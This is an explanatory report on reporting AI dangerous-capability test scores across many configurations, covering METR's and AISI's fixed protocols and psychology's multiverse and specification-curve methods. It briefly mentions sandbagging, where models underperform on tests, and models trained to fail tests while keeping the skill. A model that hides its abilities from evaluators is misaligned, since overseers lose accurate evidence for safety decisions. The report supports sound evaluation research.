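# Reporting AI capability tests across many configurations instead of one fixed protocol

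## Why one AI model gets many scores, and three ways to report them

A dangerous capability test measures whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers run these tests before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent testers also run them. The result is usually a success rate over a set of tasks, which then informs a decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" level in biology or cybersecurity needs robust safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, the safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified them. These levels are examples of capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or regulator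 requires extra safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, published a test of this sort in December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI ran all three with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do with the public versions. The safeguards are one of many settings that a tester has to choose, and most of these settings can change the score.

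### One task and its settings

An invented task shows where testers must make choices. A simulated firm has a public website, an office network behind it, and a database server that holds a payroll file. The model starts with a command line on a machine outside the firm's network and succeeds if it returns the file's contents.

The tester first has to write a prompt. They can state only the goal, or they can also explain that the exercise is an authorised security test and tell the model to map the network before attacking and to keep notes. A model that refuses the short prompt, or stops after one failed password, may work through the whole task with the longer one.

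The next factor is the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools and decides the order of its calls. A bare scaffold passes each of the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. A more elaborate one shortens long outputs, has a second copy of the model criticise the plan, and starts over when an attempt gets stuck.

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each next word. Near zero, the model tends to repeat the same attack on every run. At higher values, its attacks vary more and it makes more mistakes. Runs still differ somewhat at zero, for reasons such as how a provider's servers batch requests, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, wrote this guidance mainly for simpler question-and-answer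 tests, but says many of the practices also apply to tests of agents.

The number of attempts allowed can greatly change the score. Suppose the model gets the file in 10% of runs, where a run is one attempt at one task under one set of choices. If the tester allows ten independent runs and counts the task as solved when any of them succeeds, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, even though the model's behavior hasn't changed.

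The tester also sets a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one run, measured in word fragments called tokens. If the break-in typically takes 400,000 tokens, most runs that would otherwise succeed will fail under a cap of 200,000. Finally, the tester may fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, such as solved hacking exercises or conversations that teach it to stop refusing. An attacker can also fine-tune a model they can download, but generally not one they can reach only through a company's website.

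This work is called elicitation. It uses prompts, tools, scaffolds, extra computation or fine-tuning to bring out what a trained model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) cites research in which elicitation raised performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. On those figures, a tester who skips elicitation could mistake a model for one trained with far less compute.

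A configuration is one complete set of elicitation choices. If the tester of the payroll task tries three prompts, two scaffolds, two temperatures and two token budgets, with and without fine-tuning, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Scoring each on one attempt or on ten doubles that to 96. All the configurations together form an elicitation grid, and each one is a cell. The 96 cells need 48 × 10 = 480 runs per task, since the ten attempts also supply the one-attempt score.

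The effects of the settings can compound. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) calculate in *Frontier Lag* that if nine settings each preserve 95% of a model's performance, together they would preserve 63%, and at 90% each, only 39%. This calculation assumes the settings are independent, but they warn that in practice settings interact. For example, a good scaffold may make up for a poor prompt. Varying one setting at a time can miss these interactions, which is a reason to test combinations.

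Papers often report scores without the information needed to place them in such a grid. Gringras and Salahshoor audited 18,574 papers that test language models. Among the full-text articles on reasoning models, which can write out intermediate steps before they answer, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. They argue that a capability claim without its elicitation details is only a claim about a testing configuration. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, go further and treat every score as an inference that presupposes a theory of what being capable means.

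### Success and failure do not weigh the same

If the model returns the payroll file even once, and the tester rules out a shortcut such as a copy of the answer in the test environment, the model can do the task. A failure has many more possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, the prompt may have triggered a refusal, or the budget may have run out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it does elsewhere. Researchers have observed this in experiments.

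*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this asymmetry a commonplace, and says a claim that a model cannot do something "is only as good as the effort spent asking". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real misuse. But as ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the whole point of the tests is to put an upper limit on capabilities, because a company that wants to release a model without extra safeguards has to show that the model falls short of the threshold.

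The asymmetry needs two qualifications. The first concerns what "can" means. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical definition on which a system has a capability if it would *reliably* succeed when it "tried", and one success in ten is hardly reliable. Reliability matters less for a break-in than for surgery, because an attacker who can keep trying needs to get in only once.

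Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much evidence a clean result provides in tests where people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. A clean result can be strong evidence when the harm in question is common. If a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations, the chance that 300 independent trials are all clean is about 5%. If it misbehaves in one conversation out of 100,000, the chance is 99.7%, so a clean result is almost no evidence of safety. Kaur finds current test suites adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the test procedure would bring out the behaviour in a model capable of it. If the scaffold is so poor that even a capable model would never reach the payroll file, 300 failures are no more evidence of inability than one.

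So the choice of configuration can decide whether a model crosses a threshold, and the people who make that choice often have a stake in the result. A developer whose model scores just under a threshold avoids the cost and delay of extra safeguards. A campaigner for stricter rules has the opposite interest and can look for the one configuration with an alarming result. OpenAI's written rules make it harder for the company to choose a configuration that scores low. *Preparedness Framework* passages quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) call for the highest capability settings, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, the best scaffolds available and, if the company is going to release the model's weights, fine-tuning. OpenAI also reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. But its own staff still judge which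 scaffold is the best available and when they have tried hard enough.

### Bias that needs no dishonesty

Psychologists ran into the same problem when analyzing experiments. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the many decisions a researcher makes, such as when to stop collecting data, which observations to drop and which conditions to compare. They simulated 15,000 samples of noise, in which an honest test at the usual 5% level should find an effect 5% of the time. Allowing a choice between two outcome measures and their average raised that rate to 9.5%, and combining four common kinds of flexibility raised it to 61%. They also ran a real experiment on 20 students and used the same kinds of flexibility to reach the false but statistically significant result that listening to "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles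 had made people almost a year and a half younger.

Simmons and colleagues stressed that ambiguous choices and a wish for a result are enough to mislead researchers, even without malice. Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can go wrong even when running only one analysis. They write *y* for the data, φ for the analysis choices and *T* for the test result. With preregistration, a dated public record of a study's plan made before the data are collected, φ is fixed and the result is *T*(*y*; φ). In outright fishing, the researcher tries many versions of φ and reports the best. The case between these is *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), where the researcher runs one analysis but its details depend on how the data happened to look. Different data would have led the same honest researcher to make different choices, which would have seemed just as obvious.

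Their examples include two 2013 papers from the same journal on women's behaviour over the menstrual cycle. One counted days 6 to 14 as fertile and compared them with all other days, while the other counted days 7 to 14 as fertile and compared them with days 17 to 25. Both found significant effects, and either rule would have looked like standard practice.

An AI tester's choices can depend on the results in the same way. Suppose the model fails the payroll task. The tester reads the transcript, finds that the scaffold cut off a long file listing, fixes it and reruns the test, and the score goes up. Nobody would have looked for that fault if the first score had been high. A developer surprised by a high score is more likely to look for leaked answers, and removing them lowers the score. Each repair is sound, and the International Network is right to tell evaluators to read transcripts, especially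 failed and anomalous ones. But if testers stop looking for faults once the score looks right, the final score will be biased towards what they expected.

The parallel with psychology is imperfect. In the simulations of Simmons and colleagues, there was no real effect to find, so every positive result was false. But a model that returns the payroll file under the forty-eighth configuration really has done so. A low score picked out from many is therefore more misleading than a high one. Luck can still raise a high score considerably. If all 48 configurations had a true success rate of 30% on a set of 20 tasks, and luck affected each independently, the highest score would on average be a little over 50%. Testers can correct for this by choosing the configuration on one set of tasks and reporting its score on held-out tasks, which they kept aside during tuning. The International Network counts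 failure to do this among the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

### Three ways to report

Simmons and colleagues initially proposed disclosure as a remedy. They asked authors to report every experimental condition and, if they had dropped observations, to give the results with those observations included. They asked reviewers to require proof that a finding did not depend on arbitrary decisions. *False-Positive Citations* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2018), a later retrospective, especially emphasized preregistration. Disclosure and preregistration both have counterparts in AI testing, which also has a third practice that comes from trying to find a model's limits.

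With a **fixed protocol**, the tester chooses one configuration before testing the model and reports the resulting score. This takes less work than testing many configurations, makes models easy to compare and prevents the tester from picking a favorable result afterwards. But if the prompt or scaffold suits the model poorly, the score understates what the model can do, and the report doesn't show by how much. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, has published an example protocol for testing AI agents.

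To report **the best score after open-ended tuning**, the tester improves the configuration until the score stops rising, then reports the best version's score, ideally on held-out tasks. This method comes closest to what a determined attacker would do, so it suits testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold. But the score also depends on the tester's skill, budget and patience, and a tester who would prefer a low score can stop early.

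**All scores from a declared grid.** The tester lists the options for each choice in advance, runs every combination and publishes every score. Psychologists call the equivalent for data analysis a multiverse analysis, and one way to display it is a specification curve, which plots all the results in order of size. Readers can see how far the score moves and which choices move it, and they would notice if the tester left out an unwelcome score. But every added option raises the cost of testing, and whoever draws up the list can fill it with weak prompts and small budgets, so that a capable model appears to fail in almost every combination.

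The approaches can overlap. A tester can preregister a grid as easily as a single configuration, and the grid's highest score can substitute for a tuned result if the options are strong enough. The International Network regards preregistration as best practice for AI tests, though it defines preregistration as having plans reviewed and approved before work with the model begins and does not mention a public record.

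Whether the grid is worth adopting depends first on how long it takes to run. 480 runs for one small task is a lot when a single run can take hours, and a smaller subset may or may not lead to the same conclusions. The grid also has to make cherry-picking harder than a fixed protocol does, even when an interested party writes the list of options. Finally, regulators have to be able to use it. To apply a threshold rule, they must decide whether a model is above or below a line, and a grid may produce 96 scores that fall on both sides.

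## Fixed test protocols at METR and the UK AI Security Institute

METR and AISI each publish a running series of scores that tracks AI progress from model to model. In both series, a model's headline score comes from one configuration. Both organisations know that another configuration could give a different score, and AISI says its choice makes models look weaker than they are. Their reasons for fixing a configuration anyway are the best available case against testing many configurations.

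### METR's elicitation guidelines

In 2024, METR published guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities, and it still follows them in outline. It wanted a score that reflects what other people could plausibly get the model to do later, without the evaluator having to do all that work first. Someone who steals a model can fine-tune it, and the users of a popular model will try far more prompts and tools than any tester. METR also worried that a developer could train a model to fail the test tasks while keeping the underlying skill, which is harder to do when evaluators actively elicit the model's abilities.

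The evaluator starts by fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools, and putting it in the best scaffold they have. At a minimum, the scaffold should let the model reason step by step, use a command line and keep track of a task too long to fit in its context window. If the evaluator has several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that scores highest.

The evaluator then runs this agent (the model and its scaffold) on a set of development tasks, then reviews and sorts the failures. Some are spurious, meaning that an easy fix for them would work on almost any task. On the payroll task, for example, the scaffold might cut off the end of the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its token budget left. METR's rule of thumb is that an attentive person without subject expertise could spot a bad habit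 of this sort, and that it keeps recurring in the same direction.

METR calls a failure real when it has no obvious fix. For example, the model might misunderstand how the database stores passwords, or fail to use something it read early in the run. A trade-off is a failure that the evaluator could easily fix on one task, but at the risk of making performance worse on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens before it reaches the database server, but one that checks less will make careless mistakes on other tasks.

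The evaluator has to fix every spurious failure and make a good-faith attempt to fix the real ones. For failures that involve trade-offs, they can either look for a reasonable fix on the development tasks or treat the failure as spurious from then on. They can stop once no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with all the major causes of failure. If new causes keep turning up, they can also stop after dealing with the five most important.

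The evaluator then freezes the agent and runs it on the test tasks. Real failures count, but if a failure is spurious, the evaluator can repair the fault and rerun the task, patch it by hand and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. The evaluator therefore keeps some discretion after the freeze, but nearly all of it favours the model. METR says evaluators must not use their discretion over reruns and exclusions to lower the total score, and it treats a significantly lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. An evaluator who suspects that a bug gave the model an undeserved success may alter the task and rerun it only if the bug is clear or if a new human attempt shows that the task has become easier. These rules bias the score upward, which is safer than biasing it downward.

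Outsiders can check much of this. Evaluators should summarize what went wrong in every failed test run and give a reason for accepting the failure, and a third party can compare both with the transcript. METR also lists warning signs. Widely varying scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten, suggest a fault in the task or the elicitation. Failures on easy tasks point to poor elicitation, and a development score far above the test score suggests that the evaluator has tuned the agent too closely to the development tasks. At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team then tries to find one.

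This protocol is only partly fixed, because METR sets the search procedure in advance but the evaluator chooses a configuration after working with the model. The final agent suits the model better than one chosen beforehand would, but choosing it takes more human judgement. An evaluator who wanted a low score could make little effort to fix the real failures during development, and transcripts of the test runs would not show this. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

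### From a score to a decision

METR built the guidelines into an example protocol for judging whether an AI system could cause serious harm by acting on its own. It wanted a test that a developer could specify ahead of time, score mostly objectively and open to an outside auditor. It also wanted a small team to be able to finish the test in about a month for less than $2 million. Ten evaluations a year at that price would come to $20 million, and METR thought spending much more than that would start to strain the smallest of the leading developers. Each task gets a token budget worth at least twice what a human would be paid to do it.

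The protocol turns the results into one number, a horizon in hours. Tasks at level *L* take a human between 4^*L* and 4^(*L*+1) minutes, so level 0 covers one to four minutes and level 6 covers 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages and converts the total, *T*, into hours with *H* = 4^*T*/60. In one of METR's examples, an agent succeeds at 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks on the first five levels and at none above. The total is 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours. METR considered it unlikely that a model scoring below one hour would pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even if the developer later scaled it up fourfold.

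METR also anticipated that developers might be tempted to keep testing until they get the result they want. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that its model is under a threshold, and the confidence interval after one round of runs still includes the threshold, it can keep rerunning all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold. But it has to apply a statistical correction for having chosen when to stop. Otherwise, it must treat the model as over the threshold.

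### METR's current routine

METR's best-known measure today is the 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates on more than a hundred software tasks and reading off where the curve crosses 50%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a simpler version of the routine in the 2024 guidelines. Staff try the model on a small development set, choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run every task in a larger test set six times, for about 1,000 independent runs. The runs could finish in a day, but the whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks because the infrastructure breaks or the tasks need repairs. Reviewers check whether the model had enough tokens and whether any of its successes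 came from exploiting a loophole in the scoring.

The International Network suggests nearly the opposite of METR's split. As a starting point, it proposes two to five tasks for a first look, 70% to 80% for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score, though it adds that the number of tuning tasks matters more than the percentage. METR's split makes the final score more precise because more tasks count toward it, but leaves fewer tasks for tuning the agent.

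Keeping such a series comparable takes work whenever the test changes. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a human eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and moved to Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software. It then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the figures shifted somewhat. By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable even on the enlarged set. METR updated the measure again in November, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and some open-ended ones, including one in which models designed new AI tests and METR researchers scored them,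 finding none useful.

Revising a test plan also gives developers a chance to choose tests that produce the results they want, which a fixed plan should prevent. METR's example protocol recommends pausing to build better tests once a model reaches a worrying score, but METR itself points out that a developer in that position has a strong incentive to skew them.

### Whether METR's scaffolds hold models back

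METR takes most of its measurements with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, before each step, one copy of the model gives strategic advice, several others propose actions, and a further group rates the proposals and picks one. Sceptics have asked whether these scaffolds can match Claude Code and Codex, coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI have put far more effort into and optimised for their own models. If the products do much better, METR's published time horizons are too low.

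In February 2026, METR compared time horizons across scaffolds for two models. It already had time horizons for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in ReAct and OpenAI's GPT-5 in Triframe, so it measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. METR read transcripts from tasks where Claude Code or Codex did much worse than its own scaffolds. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and it rescored those runs.

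METR compared the scaffolds using the bootstrap, a method for estimating how much a result depends on chance. It drew many random samples from the real results, with some results appearing more than once in a sample and others not at all, and recalculated both time horizons for each sample. The share of samples in which one scaffold had the longer time horizon shows how strongly the data support it over the other, and a share of 50% means the data support neither scaffold.

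With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the bootstrap samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was ahead in about 85%. That favors METR's own scaffold but falls well short of the roughly 97.5% that a conventional significance test would need. These shares don't measure the size of the difference. A result near 50% could mean that the scaffolds perform alike, or that there are too few tasks to tell them apart. METR's earlier trials of both products with other models also showed no major improvement, which makes a large undetected advantage less likely.

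Quadrupling the token budget barely changed the preliminary time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 originally had a budget of 8 million tokens per run, and GPT-5 had 16 million. When METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, the curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off, so more tokens might have raised its score. METR therefore ran that pairing again with 32 million tokens per run.

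The products may still have been at a disadvantage for other reasons. Programmers mostly use them interactively, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, though no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes kept following a four-step plan after finding at the last step that its solution was poor. METR thought that small changes, such as prompts telling the agents not to give up early, could bring moderate gains. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, which might be much better at using Codex, although METR doubted that switching would more than double the time horizon. The check is therefore good evidence that the products, with little modification, do no better than METR's scaffolds on these tasks, but weaker evidence about what a team could get out of them after weeks of tuning.

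In a footnote to the comparison, METR reports preliminary measurements in which Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 seemed to do better in Triframe. METR did not give the size of either gap. If both results hold up, using ReAct for every model would favor Opus 4.5, and using Triframe would favor GPT-5. METR avoids this by choosing a scaffold for each model, but it then compares scores from different configurations. Counting the preliminary measurements, METR has tried each of the two models in three scaffolds, which amounts to a small grid.

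### Why AISI keeps a cap that it knows is too low

AISI has held its configuration more constant than METR has. AISI's 2026 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives time horizons for hacking tasks at 80% reliability. Every model works in the same simple scaffold with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says this understates what models can do. In its simulated company networks, it allows up to 100 million tokens and expects scores would keep rising beyond that.

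It gives two reasons for keeping the cap. The first is that a fixed cap makes results comparable over time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Because every model had the same token budget, readers can rule out larger budgets as an explanation for the rapid growth.

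The other reason is that without the cap AISI would have no time horizon to report. Estimating one requires tasks that the model fails, and AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt even with the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Even with the cap, the tasks are almost too easy for the best models, and AISI is building harder tests.

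AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes of expert work when it has AISI's setup and 2.5 million tokens, and when the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. This wording clearly states what statisticians call the estimand, the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate. Readers who ignore the conditions can mistake 16 minutes for the limit of what the model can do.

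AISI notes that recent models gain disproportionately from larger token budgets, so a cap of 2.5 million tokens probably understates a new model's ability more than an old one's. Progress may therefore be faster than the capped series shows.

### AISI's checklist for trying other configurations

In its other work, AISI experiments with different setups to find better ones, and in 2025 it standardised these experiments with a checklist. Researchers establish a baseline so that they can tell whether a new prompt or scaffold has helped, choose a specific type of analysis and run a small pilot study. They must also keep information from leaking between the tasks they tune on and those they test on. For elicitation, they fix egregious failures, make sure that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might raise its score. They report failures as well as successes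 in a common format, mainly so that colleagues do not repeat them. AISI leaves the more intuitive parts of the work as "evolving norms", which a working group coordinates.

Like METR's guidelines, the checklist standardises how testers search for a configuration but doesn't specify which one they should end up with. AISI also wants elicitation to reflect the people who might misuse a model, who differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. This is hard to do with one configuration, since testers would need at least two to represent both a lone amateur using a public chatbot and a well-funded group with its own scaffold.

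The International Network likewise tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. An evaluator who keeps this record already has many of the scores needed for a grid. However, these scores come from the tuning tasks, and the evaluator chose the settings along the way, often in response to earlier results. They are a poor substitute for scores from a list of settings declared in advance, but publishing them would take almost no extra work.

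### What a fixed configuration is good for

Fixing a configuration is easiest to justify when the aim is to compare models or follow a trend. If a protocol understated every model's time horizon by half, the published horizons would be wrong but the doubling time would still be right, because halving every point on an exponential curve does not change its growth rate. AISI can therefore defend using a weak configuration to track progress, as long as it understates each model's performance by about the same proportion. AISI's own remark about recent models and token budgets is a reason to doubt that the understatement is this uniform.

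The International Network says scoring should always be the same, since otherwise an apparent difference between models might only reflect a difference between graders. It does not apply the same rule to prompts and settings. If the aim is to learn what a model is capable of, testing it with a prompt that suits it badly reveals little, even if every other model received the same prompt.

A fixed protocol also lets METR plan for about 1,000 runs per model. Testing each further configuration in full would add about as many again. Auditing is easier too, because there is only one agent to inspect and one set of failed runs to read.

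None of this helps much with a capability threshold, where the absolute score decides the outcome. An error that cancels out of a trend can still put a dangerous model below the threshold. METR allowed that GPT-5-Codex might do up to twice as well in Codex. AISI calculates that METR's horizons have been doubling about every 4.2 months, so a twofold error equals roughly four months of AI progress. When a model falls just short of a threshold under a fixed protocol, nobody can tell from that score alone whether the model or the protocol is responsible.

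In METR's example protocol, the developer adds a safety margin to a score before comparing it with the threshold, to allow for what other people might still get out of the model. METR regards a month of unsuccessful effort by a developer's own team as "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general advances in building agents could make the same gains easy a year later. The margin has to cover both possibilities, and working out how large it should be requires running the model under other configurations.

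## Multiverse analysis and specification curves in psychology

Durante, Rae and Griskevicius (2013), one of the two menstrual-cycle papers that Gelman and Loken compared, became the test case for reporting a result under many configurations at once. Steegen et al. (2016), including Gelman, reran its analysis under every combination of a list of defensible choices. They called this a multiverse analysis.

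### The fertility study under 210 combinations

Durante and colleagues surveyed 275 women in one study and 502 in a second. They reported that single women on fertile days were less religious, more socially liberal and more inclined to vote for Barack Obama and donate to his campaign than other single women. Women in relationships showed the reverse pattern. This difference between the two groups was statistically significant for five of the six outcomes.

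The researchers had to sort the women into groups using dates and checkbox answers. Steegen et al. identified five choices in that process. Where they could, they took the alternatives for each choice from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so the original team would probably have accepted them as reasonable.

- Which days count as high and low fertility. There were five options, including the original one (days 7 to 14 against days 17 to 25) and a much broader one (days 9 to 17 against all other days).
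- How to estimate when a woman's next period will start, which determines her cycle day. The analyst can use the gap between her last two periods, the cycle length she calls typical or, in the second study only, the date she expects.
- Who counts as single. One possible answer was "dating or involved with only one partner". The analyst can treat these women as single, as Durante and colleagues did, treat them as being in a relationship, or leave them out.
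- Whether to exclude women whose cycles fall outside 25 to 35 days, going by either the calculated or the reported length.
- Whether to exclude women who were unsure of their dates.

For the second study, this gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 combinations. Sixty are inconsistent, for example because they exclude women by reported cycle length but work out the cycle day from the calculated length. That leaves 210. The first study has one option fewer, so it has 180 − 60 = 120 combinations.

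| Outcome | p-value in the original paper | Combinations with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Religiosity, first study | 0.012 | 7 of 120 (6%) |
| Religiosity, second study | 0.004 | 88 of 210 (42%) |
| Fiscal attitudes | not significant | 8% of 210 |
| Social attitudes | 0.001 | 49% of 210 |
| Voting preference | 0.004 | 46% of 210 |
| Donation preference | 0.002 | 57% of 210 |

Noise alone would on average make six of 120 combinations significant. Seven were, and Durante and colleagues had published one of them.

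The results near 50% are harder to interpret, so Steegen et al. laid out all 210 p-values in a grid to see which choices mattered. For social attitudes, the effect was nearly always significant when the women who gave the ambiguous answer counted as single, and never when they counted as being in a relationship. The finding depended on one badly worded question, and rewording it would have cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 combinations, which Steegen et al. call deflating the multiverse. For voting and donations they found no such pattern, and any of the five choices could change the result.

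They also explain why preregistration would not have solved this problem. If Durante and colleagues had registered their combination in advance, nobody could have accused them of choosing it for its result, but readers still would not have known the results of the other 209. Similarly, testing an AI model under one fixed protocol doesn't show how it would score under others.

Gelman later took a narrower view of the method. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman describe the fertility reanalysis as a post-mortem on one study and the original idea as mostly a tool for critique. Options taken from a team's own papers are a good guide to what that team might have reported but a poor one to whether fertility affects politics, which would take better measurements to establish. Similarly, in AI testing, an auditor checking a developer's claim can list the configurations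 the developer might plausibly have reported, but a tester who wants to know what the model can do needs a list of what users and attackers might try.

### Building a specification curve

In *Specification Curve*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) proposed a similar method that ends in a statistical test. Their main example was a 2014 claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, supposedly because the public takes them less seriously.

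The analyst first lists the reasonable specifications, meaning complete sets of analysis choices. A specification qualifies if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and doesn't duplicate another. Taking the logarithm of *x* + 1 or of *x* + 1.1 is effectively the same choice, so only one goes on the list. For the hurricanes, the choices included which extreme storms to drop, whether to rate names for femininity or sort them into male and female, and which regression to run. Simonsohn and colleagues arrived at 1,728 specifications. If a list is too long to run in full, they suggest drawing a random sample of a few thousand.

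The next step is to plot all the estimates from smallest to largest. A panel below them has one row for each option and marks the specifications that use it, so each vertical slice through the plot describes one specification. The hurricane estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 had the predicted sign, but only 37 were significant. The journal that published the original claim had since printed four critical letters proposing other specifications. Simonsohn and colleagues remark that critics could have chosen from nearly 1,700 specifications without a significant result, and defenders of the claim from 37 with one.

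HBS RCS's *Specification Curve Analysis*, a tutorial from a research support group at Harvard Business School, has a curve small enough to describe in full. It estimates how much more foreign cars cost than American ones in a set of 1978 data. The 48 specifications differ in which other features of the cars they control for. Six of them, taken from along the curve, look like this:

| Position on the curve | 1st | 12th | 24th | 25th | 36th | 48th |
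|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra cost of a foreign car** | $312 | $1,887 | $2,827 | $3,072 | $3,550 | $3,711 |
| Controls for fuel economy | | ● | | | ● | ● |
| Controls for trunk space | | ● | ● | ● | | ● |
| Controls for weight | | | | ● | ● | ● |
| Controls for length | | | ● | ● | ● | |
| Controls for headroom | | | | ● | | |

All 24 specifications that control for weight are in the upper half of the curve, and all 24 that don't are in the lower half. The other controls are scattered across both. The two halves therefore address different questions, because controlling for weight compares foreign cars with equally heavy American cars rather than with American cars in general, many of which are much bigger.

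The last step tests the whole curve at once. Analysts can't count significant results and apply a textbook formula, because all the specifications use the same data and their results tend to be correlated. Simonsohn and colleagues instead shuffled the hurricanes' names at random, which removes any real link between names and deaths but leaves everything else in the data intact. They ran all 1,728 specifications on each of 500 shuffled datasets. In 425 of them, at least 37 specifications were significant, the number found in the real data. This gives a p-value of 425/500 = 0.85, so the real result is not unusual for data with no link between names and deaths.

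The published version of the method offers three statistics for this comparison. HBS RCS list them as the median effect, the share of specifications with a significant effect in the predicted direction, and the average Z-value. A Z-value is an estimate divided by its standard error. The 2015 version used the share of estimates with the same sign instead of the average Z-value. Shuffling isn't appropriate if the variable of interest wasn't randomly assigned. In that case, the analyst subtracts the estimated effect from every observation and resamples from what remains, according to *Specification Curve Analysis* (Cosme, 2022).

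The test can also support a finding. In a field experiment with fictitious job applications, applications with distinctively Black names got fewer callbacks. This effect was significant in 85 of 90 specifications, and randomly shuffled data almost never produced that many significant results. A related claim, that Black applicants gained less from having a better résumé, was significant in only 13 of the 90, and shuffled data produced at least that many about 16% of the time.

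In *Specification curve analysis*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) used simulated data to check whether bad specifications can make the joint test unreliable. They chose a type of regression that was wrong for the data, and the specifications individually produced false positives more than 40% of the time. The joint test did so about 5% of the time, which is the intended rate. This shows that resampling protects against false positives from faulty statistical assumptions, but it doesn't protect against including specifications that measure the wrong thing.

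### Which choices belong in the same grid

A simulation by Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, shows how such specifications can hide a real effect. They generated data on 300 imaginary people in whom inflammation directly raised depression, with a standardised effect of 0.20. They then analysed the data as an indiscriminate researcher might, with 19 ways of measuring inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of control variables and four rules for outliers. The median effect across the 1,216 specifications was 0.01. Only 27% of the effects were significant, and some of those had the wrong sign, so a reader would have concluded that inflammation doesn't matter.

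Much of the trouble came from fatigue, which half the specifications controlled for. In the simulated data, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue, and controlling for a shared effect distorts the estimated link between its causes. Many specifications also relied on a single unreliable blood marker. Del Giudice and Gangestad dropped the specifications that theory could rule out and kept two sets of six, one for each of two plausible accounts of fatigue. The six estimates under the correct account were all significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, while those under the wrong account were close to zero. This narrowed the dispute to the role of fatigue, which the data alone could not settle.

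Their rule for building a grid sorts choices into three types:

- Type E (equivalent in principle): there is good reason to expect the options to measure the same thing about equally well. These can share a grid.
- Type N (not equivalent in principle): there is good reason to think that one option is worse, or that the options measure different things. Inferior options should be left out, and options that measure different things need separate grids.
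- Type U (uncertain): nobody knows enough to say. The researcher should explore the options separately and not pool them.

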